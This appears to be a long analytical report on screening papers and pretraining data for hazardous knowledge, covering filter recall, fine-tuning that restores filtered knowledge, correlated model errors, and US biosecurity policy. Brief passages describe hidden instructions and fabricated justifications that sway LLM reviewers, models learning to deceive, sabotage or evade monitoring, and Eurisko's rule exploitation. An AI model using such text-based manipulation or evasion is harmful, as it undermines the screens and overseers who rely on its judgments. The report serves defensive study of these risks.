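| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-stage documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Late-stage documents removed | 0% | 4.96% | 9.36% |
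| Score on fill-in questions (guessing: 25%) | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Score on multiple-choice questions (guessing: 25%) | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

### The published recall

O'Brien and colleagues report precision and recall for the keyword list but not for the classifier. The list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3% on held-out papers and rewritten versions of them. With web pages added to the test, recall was 98.2% and precision was 44.0%.

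Neither test shows how many relevant web pages the list missed. The held-out papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, so they used similar words. The team took the web pages from documents that the list had already caught. The published figures imply about 194 misses in each test, so the 1,027 relevant web pages added no misses.

The web pages give a rough idea of precision on real training data. Llama classified about 8,500 of the 75,000 pages, or 11%, as containing the target knowledge. If that is typical, about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million documents removed from the main stage were relevant. Nobody labelled a sample of the 375 million documents that the list did not remove. The list's recall was about 91% if one in 1,000 of those was relevant, and about 51% if one in 100 was.

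As in any two-stage screen, the weak filter's recall in the late stage can't be higher than the list's. O'Brien and colleagues say they didn't measure either filter on the real training data because labelling enough of it would be very hard. They infer from how little the trained models knew that recall was high enough.

### What the trained models knew

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. It also made a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and picks the highest.

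On the 1,076 fill-in questions, both filtered models scored within the range expected from guessing (about 25%, plus or minus 2.6 points). General ability hardly changed. The multiple-choice results are less impressive, since the weakly filtered model kept half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. That remaining lead could come from leftover knowledge or just from skill at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such skill explains why the two kinds of question also gave different results in another of their experiments.

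The strong filter removed nearly four million more late-stage documents than the weak one, but the differences between their scores are small enough to be due to chance. Most of those extra documents were probably harmless.

The team also tried to teach the filtered models the target subjects, training them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Their scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The result is also evidence that the documents the filter missed hadn't taught the models much beyond what the test questions brought out, since a little further training should have revived such knowledge quickly.

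### Why low scores don't give recall

Recall is the share of hazardous documents a filter catches, while the models' scores reflect the combined effect of everything it missed. A filter could miss 100,000 pages that repeat textbook facts without affecting the scores, and so do better than one that missed a few hundred detailed papers. Two further training passes through text from the 24,453 papers, which include the sources of the questions, didn't bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered one, so a filter could presumably miss thousands of similar papers without much visible effect.

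The limit on the effect also applies only to these models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. Even the unfiltered model scored just 11 points above guessing on the fill-in questions. A more capable model might learn much more from the same missed documents.

A model's average score can also be close to chance even if the filter missed one subject completely. Suppose that subject accounts for 5% of the questions, and the model gets 80% of those right and guesses on the other 95%. Its score would be 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 25%, or 27.75%, barely outside the range expected from guessing. Separate scores for each subject would help, but only for subjects that the questions cover. *DETER* (2026), which tests a related method on medical knowledge, also leaves open how much a missed subdomain matters.

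Some evidence comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed different groups of viral proteins from the training data. This lowered performance on the removed virus families but had little effect on the others. A filter that misses a family would therefore leave most of the model's ability with that family intact, however well it filtered the rest.

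Testing the trained model is much more informative than testing the classifier alone. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chosen classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on test documents written by a language model. But filtering with it lowered the trained model's score on questions about such weapons only from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept two-thirds of its lead over guessing.

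Adding a second classifier made the filter worse, even though that classifier had an F1 score of 0.96. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues would have picked the wrong filter if they had relied on F1 scores. They suggest that this is because real training documents differ from the artificial ones in the test.

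### How much one missed paper matters

Missing one dangerous paper probably matters less in a training filter than in a publication screen, unless the training data contains many copies of it or the model is unusually good at learning from single examples. A preprint server that misses a dangerous protocol gives every reader an exact copy. A training filter usually handles documents that are already public, so a miss doesn't give anyone new access to the paper itself. The model also trains on the paper among hundreds of millions of others, often only once, and may not retain the details someone would need to use it.

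In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep the models from learning Spanish. They deliberately let some of the Spanish through so that they could control the share of misses, which nobody can do with real hazardous text. The benefit of filtering dropped quickly when even a small share got past the filter.

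Spanish made up more than half of the training text, so missing 1% of it left about seven million tokens, all examples of the same language. Hazardous documents are much rarer, and a specific technique may appear in only a few of them. The result may therefore be less alarming for a filter with 98% recall than it sounds. The number and content of the missed documents probably matter more than the percentage missed.

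Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates misses better. During training, documents labelled as hazardous change only a small, reserved part of the model, which the developer later deletes. Unlabelled documents on the same subject also tend to change mostly that part. In one run, the remaining model learned only as much from 144 million tokens of missed Spanish text as an ordinary model would have learned from about one million. In a similar test on biology articles from Wikipedia, the method needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

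Researchers disagree about whether missed documents matter more in larger models. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, citing evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering out medical knowledge became more effective as models grew. For their largest model, removing whole documents had the same effect on medical performance as cutting the computing power used for training by a factor of about 30. Removing only the medical passages from each document raised that factor to more than 7,000.

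These findings are compatible. Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Unfiltered models improve quickly as they grow, so the gap can widen even while the filtered models also learn more from what the filter missed. For safety, the filtered model's absolute ability matters more than the gap. Rathi and Radford also found that labelling errors did considerable damage, but that even a poor classifier could work well with a lower cut-off, given enough training. This is a good argument for favouring recall, especially as O'Brien and colleagues removed over 8% of their documents with little loss of general ability.

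### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering can't stop a model from using hazardous text that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of papers on the target subjects. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. A model with a search tool could get around even a good filter by finding the papers online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a paper could also read it without the model. But a model that explains the paper might still be a real help to a beginner.

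Further training can also undo the filter's effect. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data, their models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, and larger models lost more performance. Restoring it cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model, which had three billion parameters. Viral proteins missed by the filter are unlikely to explain the recovery, because the team could identify viral proteins from database labels and sequence similarity, which is much easier than judging whether a paper is hazardous.

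The $80 excludes the cost of finding suitable data, which is low for proteins because most protein data is public. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and it measured performance on viral proteins in general rather than the ability to cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the data were already available. That may be too low, because the training run behind the estimate didn't bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one. But O'Brien and colleagues accept that a longer run would cost little more. They expect data to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. A developer's collection of removed documents could therefore help someone undo the filter. O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private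 as a precaution.

### Filtering out AI papers

Chen and colleagues suggest using the same approach on AI research, but they didn't test it. A developer could remove papers that describe effective ways for an AI system to deceive people, sabotage work or cheat in training, so that a model would be less able to do these things and perhaps less likely to try.

The results from biology may not carry over. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. In earlier studies they discuss, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. By that reasoning, a filter might keep a model from learning how a particular monitoring system works without making the model more honest.

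A filter for hazardous documents would also remove a lot of safety research, because a paper on catching deceptive models usually has to explain how they deceive. The developer would need to check whether the filtered model knew less about evading safety researchers and whether it had become worse at helping them.

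## Why papers are missed: the cases compared

The table compares twelve of the cases described so far.

| Case | Target | Text read | Who made the reference labels | Recall measured? | Headline number | Known about misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Papers on three materials-science topics | Title and abstract | The research team | Yes | Recall of 88–98% for GPT-5.6 Sol | One test had at most 16 relevant papers |
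| Sanghera and colleagues | Studies for 23 medical reviews | Title and abstract | The original reviewers | Yes | Recall of 90% for GPT-4o | Another company's model missed 17 of the same 26 studies |
| Huotala and colleagues | Papers for 24 software reviews | Title and abstract | The original reviewers | Yes | Recall of 33–48% for models from 2026 | Clearer criteria recovered few of them |
| Caswell and colleagues | Biology papers of dual-use concern | Title and abstract | One expert | Yes, on 272 abstracts | Recall of about 90% | Papers without the expert's keywords may never have entered the test |
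| Sharma and colleagues | Dual-use biology preprints | Title and abstract | Nobody | No | 232 of 1,000 flagged | No expert checked the 50,352 preprints that the filter dropped |
| Epoch AI | AI models in biology | Abstract, then full text | Nobody | No | 1,196 models from about 34,000 papers | The team dropped 165 papers because of their price |
| ETO | AI safety articles | Title and abstract | Staff | Yes | Recall of 79.8% | Unclear articles count as irrelevant, so losing them is not a miss |
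| Silva and Oduro | AI safety papers at ten venues | Title and abstract | A second model, with one author settling disagreements | No | 3.1% of 69,290 papers | Nobody read the papers that both models dropped |
| Nishi and colleagues | Papers with ethical problems | Full paper, read by people | Nobody | No | 83% of resubmissions kept the flagged methods | Usually only one reviewer raised the concern |
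| Hashemi and colleagues | Harm in research proposals | Full proposal | Nobody | No | Three models agreed on harmfulness but not on feasibility or soundness | The test had no harmless proposals |
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two safety proposals | Full proposals | Ten researchers | No, only accuracy on pairs | 60%, against 77% for researchers | Models did worst when both proposals answered the same question |
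| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents on hazardous biology | Full document | Compilers of a paper collection, and a model for web pages | Keyword stage only | Recall of 98% | Nobody labelled a sample of the 375 million documents that the list let through |

Researchers measured recall in five of the twelve cases, and for only one stage of a sixth. In all five, the screen ran on titles and abstracts already collected, so the figures leave out papers that were never collected. Only Caswell and colleagues measured recall for hazardous papers, but those were biology papers, and nobody has measured it for hazardous AI papers.

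### The definition or the filter leaves the paper out

A screen can work as designed and still leave out a paper that someone else would flag. Silva and Oduro's first stage, for example, put only 27% of another team's 1,882 safety papers in its own safety class. ETO's *How we define AI safety* excludes articles on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some governments, because it counts only the direct effects of a deployed system. An analyst who studies threats to society might call that a miss, and a better classifier wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it is about the definition.

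*Unintentional AI safety research*, a post on LessWrong, proposes searching technical papers for results that matter to safety even though nobody intended them to. Its example is Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which exploited a loophole in the rules of a role-playing game to win the US championship in 1981 and 1982. Exploiting rules in this way is now a standard worry about AI systems, but a screen that requires safety to be a paper's purpose or main subject would miss Lenat's work.

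There is also strong evidence that keyword filters miss papers. A search for "gain of function" would have missed 50 of 62 relevant papers in the collection by Godbold and colleagues. The choice of keyword list also greatly affects how many papers a filter removes. When Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, filtered a collection of coronavirus papers, their shortest list removed 0.46% of the papers and their longest removed 70.40%. These percentages are shares of the whole collection, not recall, but if 1% of the papers were hazardous, the shortest list could have caught at most 46% of them.

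Filters that don't use keywords can also exclude papers. ETO drops every article without an English title or abstract, and it already has few Chinese-language publications because Chinese policies make them hard to obtain. People also miss papers when they search only in the usual places. Li and colleagues used a broad search and model screening to build their glass dataset and found usable papers in 38 research fields, while the older dataset they compared it with drew on seven.

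How much the bioRxiv filter lost is unknown.

### The text does not show the hazard

A screen that reads only abstracts can't find dangerous details that appear only in the methods section or the code. The evidence for this kind of loss is fairly good, but it comes from other tasks. In one medical study, models working from abstracts missed about a tenth of the papers on gene variants. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* looked for the organisations behind safety papers in only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments, and estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. Some records have no abstract at all. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, had none for 602 of its 1,484 records and had to assess those another way.

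Wording can hide a hazard that is in the text. Authors do reword flagged papers, as 153 of the 446 ICLR resubmissions show, but nobody has run a screen on both versions to see whether the later one is more likely to be missed. Papers can also be missed because of rewording unrelated to hazards. The three-conference count lacks the full text of 45 safety papers from ICML 2026 because their titles had changed significantly before publication.

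The evidence is thinnest for hazards that arise only when someone repurposes a paper or combines it with other work. It consists mainly of harmful uses that models proposed in the test by Hashemi and colleagues, which nobody carried out. Sharma and colleagues argue that technical detail in preprints becomes more dangerous when a language model can adapt it for people with little expertise and companies sell the laboratory services those people would need. Their argument is plausible, but they haven't measured the effect.

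Their screen scores one paper at a time. Checking combinations would be a much bigger job, because 52,713 preprints form about 1.4 billion pairs. At the $0.0041 that Li and colleagues paid per abstract, screening every pair would cost about $5.7 million. That estimate excludes the extra text in each pair and any combination of three or more papers. It's also unclear which paper in a harmful pair should be flagged, so recall figures may not count these misses.

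### The judge is inconsistent or swayed

The evidence for inconsistent judgments is the most direct, because some of it comes from a hazard screen. GPT-4.1 scored the same bioRxiv papers inconsistently on several criteria, and two NeurIPS committees given the same submissions mostly flagged different papers. It is less clear how many misses this causes, because an inconsistent judge also flags papers that a more consistent one would not.

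There is good evidence that submitted text can sway the model assessing it, but that evidence comes from checklists and peer review. Fabricated justifications made a GPT-4 checklist assistant more lenient, and hidden instructions raised the scores models gave in reviews. Nobody has shown how often either tactic would get a hazardous paper past a current screen.

### When language models change

A screen can also get worse even if no one changes it. The clearest evidence comes from screening for AI-assisted writing, which journals and conferences already do. In 2026 NeurIPS ran a commercial detector on submissions to one track and then rejected 178 of them, 18.4% of the total.

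In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT, and had 23 model versions rewrite each one. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released these versions between June 2023 and August 2026. The researchers then trained small language models to tell the rewrites from the originals, and set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written abstracts.

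Detectors trained on rewrites by the same version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of that version's rewrites. In practice, a new version's text arrives before anyone has trained a detector on it. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. For GPT-5 they caught 26.6%, and for Meta's Muse-Glimmer only 3.8%, although detection had been above 99% for the Meta version just before it. Newer training data didn't solve the problem, since detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

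Differences in vocabulary explain much of the pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much the word frequencies of two versions differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no words in common). The larger the difference, the worse detection carried over from one version to the other (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

Having rewrites from all 23 versions helped, but the screens still had to trade one kind of error for the other:

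| Screen | Human-written abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, flagging if any one does | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| The same 23, with stricter cut-offs | about 1% | about 17% |
| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram, a commercial detector | 0.02% | 79.8% |

Pangram missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, so a buyer who had tested it only on those would have had no warning about Muse-Glimmer. Pangram's miss rate also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

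The analogy with hazard screening is only partial. These detectors look for signs of who wrote the text, and a new language model changes those signs directly but doesn't change what an experiment does. A prompted model that reads for meaning should also handle new vocabulary better than a small classifier trained on word patterns. But Nakajima and Mizuno could make as many correctly labelled examples as they liked, while retraining a hazard screen requires experts to find and label new hazardous papers.

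The weakness probably does carry over to keyword lists and trained classifiers, because they depend on vocabulary and AI research changes its vocabulary quickly. In the three-conference count, there were almost no papers on scheming, monitoring or dangerous-capability evaluations until after 2022, so a classifier trained before then would have had hardly any examples. Replacing the screening model is also risky, because the 2026 models missed more of the relevant software papers than the older GPT-4o did.

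### What a second opinion can catch

Suppose two screens each find 90% of the hazardous papers, and an operator keeps any paper that either one flags. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the hazardous papers. If they miss the same papers, together they still miss 10%, as one would alone.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. If the screens miss shares m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

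share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With two 10% miss rates, this is 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Missed by both | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| 0.41 | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

The correlation of about 0.41 between the two models' misses comes from the medical reviews, where GPT-4o missed 26 of the 271 studies, Claude missed 48, and both missed the same 17. Claude caught nine of the 26 that GPT-4o missed.

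The other two middle values are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim only slightly more often (9.8% versus 8.9%), and this difference disappeared with another way of reading the verdicts. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, so an operator who picks a weaker second model just because another company made it may gain nothing.

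Adding more models has limited value when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In general, k judges with an average error correlation of φ are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

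Kohli's panel decided by majority, which suits a search for the right answer better than a search for hazards. The best single judge was wrong on 28% of the items, and at least one of the nine was right on many of those. A screen that keeps a paper if any model flags it could therefore catch papers that the best model misses, but it would also raise more false alarms. Using better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

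Running the same model again helps only with papers on which its verdict varies. If it flags a hazardous paper in 30% of runs, the chance of at least one flag in three runs is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests that some errors would persist across runs. All four models got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence.

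The next table applies this to each cause. The entries are inferences, because nobody has tested them on hazardous papers.

| Cause of the miss | Another run of the same model | A second model reading the same text |
|---|---|---|
| The definition excludes the paper | No help | No help |
| The first filter drops it | No help | No help |
| The hazard is outside the text | No help | Rarely helps |
| The wording hides it | Rarely helps | Sometimes helps |
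| The judge is inconsistent | Often helps | Often helps |
| The text sways the judge | Rarely helps | Helps if the second model is less susceptible |
| The hazard needs another paper or a new use | Rarely helps | Rarely helps |
| The field or its vocabulary has changed | No help | Helps if the second model is more up to date |

A shared filter also limits how much extra models can improve recall. If the filter keeps 80% of the hazardous papers and each model finds 90% of those, adding a second model with independent errors raises recall from 72% to 79%, but no number of models can raise it above 80%.

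Gorbett and colleagues can expose some shared errors without expert labels by asking about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But this check doesn't catch a model that confidently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so a hazard screen that consistently judged a dangerous paper harmless would pass.

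People can find those misses by reading excluded papers. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software-testing research, Claude Opus 4.8 excluded 2,067 records, and people then checked 207 of them, sampled by the model's reason for exclusion. Sampling this way can show which criterion is causing misses. But the sample is so small that even if it had contained no misses, roughly 30 of the excluded records could still have been relevant, compared with the 178 that the model kept.

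### Where the cases conflict

The sharpest contrast is that models score high on clear criteria, but agreement on harm and value is weak. The best model in materials science had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on every topic. But the best model in the test of safety proposals matched researchers' judgments on only 60% of pairs, and three models differed on how feasible a misuse was. People disagree too, as three specialists did on seven of 22 virus studies.

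The type of question explains much of this. In the software reviews, models agreed far better on a paper's topic than on a criterion that required judgment. Clear instructions aren't enough to solve the problem, since rewriting the criteria for the hardest of those reviews barely helped.

The committee of models in *SciHazard* closely matched experts' hazard ratings, which seems to contradict the other cases. But the ratings depended heavily on detailed rules, and models and experts who apply the same rules can miss the same papers. For example, if a rule clears any paper with a defensive purpose, both will pass a dangerous paper that has one.

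The cases also give conflicting evidence on how much of a paper to screen. Abstracts leave out details that a hazard screen needs, but the small Llama model did worse with the full text.

A single screen's recall will probably vary a great deal across hazardous AI papers. A paper that releases a working attack on a common system should be nearly as easy to recognise as a paper on lithium extraction. A paper on a bias-measuring tool that someone could use for manipulation is closer in difficulty to the safety proposals. Suppose a screen finds 90% of the obvious cases and 40% of the subtle ones. On a test set with four obvious cases for every subtle one, its recall would be 80%. In an archive with equal numbers of each, its recall would be 65%, and most of the papers it missed would be subtle cases.

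## What policy should assume about papers that were not flagged

A paper that a screen doesn't flag is less likely to be hazardous than it was before screening. How much less depends on the screen's recall:

odds after = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)

The table applies this to the invented archive in which 20 of 10,000 papers are hazardous and the screen has a 5% false-positive rate.

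| Recall | Chance that an unflagged paper is hazardous |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 50% | 1 in 950 |
| 5% | 1 in 500 |

In the last row, the screen flags hazardous and harmless papers equally often, so the lack of a flag is no evidence that a paper is harmless. Recall for hazardous AI papers is unknown, so policymakers can't tell which row applies.

### The rules in late 2026

US rules on dual-use biology changed twice in little more than a year. An executive order in May 2025 told federal funders to pause research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The order also overrode how NIH, the main US funder of medical research, had been applying the 2024 dual-use policy, according to the agency's *Implementation Update*. The July 2026 policy then replaced the 2024 one.

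The paused projects didn't restart at that point. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps them on hold until the agency issues its own requirements, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused in September. Funding agencies had until 17 November to publish guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees.

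The policy doesn't require journals or preprint servers to screen papers. A researcher's plan for reducing risk may include telling a journal about the work before submitting it, but according to the U.S. Government summary, the policy isn't meant to impede publication of basic or applied research.

AI gets even lighter treatment. The White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology instead of banning it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous computer-designed agent. It covers only the life sciences, so it does not apply to a paper on automated cyberattacks.

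Preprint servers do some screening of their own. In one stage of bioRxiv's screening, volunteer scientists ask whether a manuscript is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public (bioRxiv, 2022). They send doubtful cases to staff, who can consult the founders or outside advisers. "Harm" includes conclusions that might frighten the public, so the question is much broader than dual use. Sharma and colleagues say that bioRxiv hasn't meaningfully updated its dual-use policy since the rise of generative AI.

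Less is known about arXiv and medRxiv, bioRxiv's medical counterpart. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a forum proposal to help preprint servers reject dangerous papers, quotes Richard Sever, a founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, as saying that such screening is desirable and "already happens to an extent". He also said that the two servers were in regular contact with arXiv. His remarks don't cover what the servers check for or how much they miss.

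At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, ethics review starts when a reviewer notices a problem. Neither these conferences nor the US policy requires an independent check of every AI paper for hazards. Many other countries have even less in place. Sharma and colleagues counted fewer than 25 countries with a formal framework for overseeing dual-use research.

### Treating unflagged papers as cleared

The main argument for treating unflagged papers as cleared is that few people are qualified to judge hazards, and nearly all the unflagged papers they reviewed would be harmless. With 90% recall in the invented archive, holding the 9,483 unflagged papers for review would delay 9,481 harmless ones to catch two. Authors also need a decision eventually.

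Delaying papers reduces safety as well as convenience, because researchers fighting an outbreak depend on one another's results. Sharma and colleagues want more screening, but they say that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions partly because rapid data sharing didn't exist. They also warn that governments or institutions could misuse tools like theirs to monitor scientists or suppress legitimate research.

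Wrong flags can do lasting damage to the people who receive them. The clearest recent evidence comes from US research grants. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new US rules for high-risk pathogen research, 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused work was on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear the restrictions will leave the US less prepared for outbreaks.

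Stopping a project does more harm than holding a paper for a week, so these cases overstate the harm a preprint screen would do. But vague criteria would cause the same uncertainty for authors, who couldn't tell in advance which papers the screen would flag.

The rarity of hazardous papers does not by itself justify posting every unflagged paper without review. Suppose a review costs $50 and always catches a hazard. Reviewing all 9,483 unflagged papers would cost about $474,000, or $237,000 for each of the two hazardous ones. That is probably too much to spend on stopping one more phishing technique, but very little for stopping detailed instructions that could help someone start a pandemic. A server could therefore post most unflagged papers immediately and still send every paper in a few extremely dangerous subjects to an expert, flagged or not.

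### Treating them as unreviewed

A server could treat an unflagged paper as unreviewed rather than safe, so that authors, funders and journals can't cite the lack of a flag as evidence that somebody has checked the work. This seems the right default while the share of dual-use papers that screening catches is unknown.

US policy already treats funded research in a similar way. Even after the independent review board has examined a project, the researchers must keep checking whether it has become dangerous gain-of-function work. If it has, they must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

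Treating unflagged papers as unreviewed also gives a server a reason to screen its archive again when models or definitions improve. Rescreening all 52,713 bioRxiv preprints would cost about $216 at the $0.0041 per abstract that Li and colleagues paid. After a late flag, the server couldn't recall copies already downloaded, but it could still restrict a supplementary file or ask the authors to remove a protocol.

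Readers may soon ignore a label that appears on nearly every paper, so a short description of the check would be more useful. For example, a preprint server could state that a model screened the title and abstract for biological hazards on a certain date, that nobody read the methods, and that the share of hazardous papers the model catches is unknown. A journal editor could then decide what still needs checking.

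### Putting the safeguards elsewhere

Even a perfect publication screen would not affect papers that are already public, and authors can post a rejected paper elsewhere. The forum proposal gives the example of an angry author whose dangerous paper goes viral on Twitter after a server rejects it. Some policymakers therefore prefer safeguards at a later step that someone misusing the research can't easily avoid.

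For biology, one such step is buying synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026 that takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and verify their customers. Laboratory machines that print DNA must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it.

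These checks could stop someone from misusing an idea even if it came from a paper that every screen had missed. Their main weakness is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A check that relies on known dangerous sequences could also miss a newly designed one, so NTI wants the government to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

Sharma and colleagues reply that such barriers operate only after the information has spread, and that screening is the only safeguard feasible at scale before publication. That is a good reason to have both screening and later barriers, but it doesn't show that the later barriers work less well.

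The approach is harder to apply to AI papers. Someone who reads about a new way to strip a model's safeguards may need only a computer and a copy of the model. If a paper describes a flaw in a working system, the authors can warn the system's developer and wait for a fix. But developers can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so the decision to publish matters more for attacks on open-weight models.

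### The danger of a public list

A screen also produces a list of the papers most likely to be dangerous. This list saves experts a lot of reading, and it would do the same for anyone who wants to misuse the research.

A commenter on the forum proposal warns that specific, public criteria for rejection could show less sophisticated misusers which topics experts consider dangerous. The commenter also warns that if rejected papers ended up together on another site, hazardous work would be unusually concentrated there, but still supports the project and thinks these risks are manageable.

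Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check a hidden list for bias or mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say they are releasing their prompts, scoring rules and annotated dataset so that others can verify the results. A dataset that identifies the highest-scoring papers would make them easier to find, even though all the papers were already public.

A server could instead publish the number of flags, the results of its audits and the reasons for its decisions in general terms, and give the list itself only to vetted auditors. The US review board will have to do something similar, since it must report publicly each year on its recommendations while leaving out details that could compromise security. Authors should still learn why their paper was flagged and be able to appeal, even though some would use the explanation to reword the paper.

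### How many papers an audit must read

By the rule of three, experts who check about 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged papers and find no misses can say with 95% confidence that the elusion rate (the share of unflagged papers that are hazardous) is at most 0.1%. To lower that limit to 0.01%, they need to check about 30,000 and still find no misses. The table assumes 100,000 unflagged papers, 100 hazardous papers that the screen caught, and five minutes per check.

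| Checks without a miss | Highest elusion rate | Most misses | Lowest recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 9% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 91% | 2,500 hours |

Here, even an elusion rate of 0.1% is compatible with missing half the hazardous papers. A rule should therefore set a target for recall and base the sample size on it.

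An audit that allows no misses will also fail many good screens. If the true elusion rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 papers has about a 22% chance of containing no misses. A fairer rule would let auditors read more papers after finding a miss. To support the same limit, they would need to read about 4,700 papers in total if they found one miss, and about 6,300 if they found two.

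Auditors who recognise only half the hazardous papers they read must read twice as many papers to find the same number of hazardous ones. They could estimate the share they recognise by having colleagues mix known hazardous papers into the sample.

The same arithmetic applies to the grant audits in the US policy. If agencies received 10,000 negative attestations and the review board audited the maximum of 25% without finding a wrong one, up to about ten could still be wrong.

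### Looking where misses are likely

Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on suspicious papers, such as those that scored just below the threshold or that two models disagreed about. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 unflagged papers scored just below the threshold and include 40 misses, while the other 95,000 include 20.

| | Random sample of 3,000 | Targeted sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
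| Read from the 5,000 near the threshold | about 150 | 2,000 |
| Read from the other 95,000 | about 2,850 | 1,000 |
| Misses found, on average | 1.8 | 16.2 |

The targeted sample finds nine times as many misses, and each one can help the operator improve the screen. But extrapolating its raw miss rate of 16 in 3,000 papers to the whole set would give about 530 misses, when the true number is 60.

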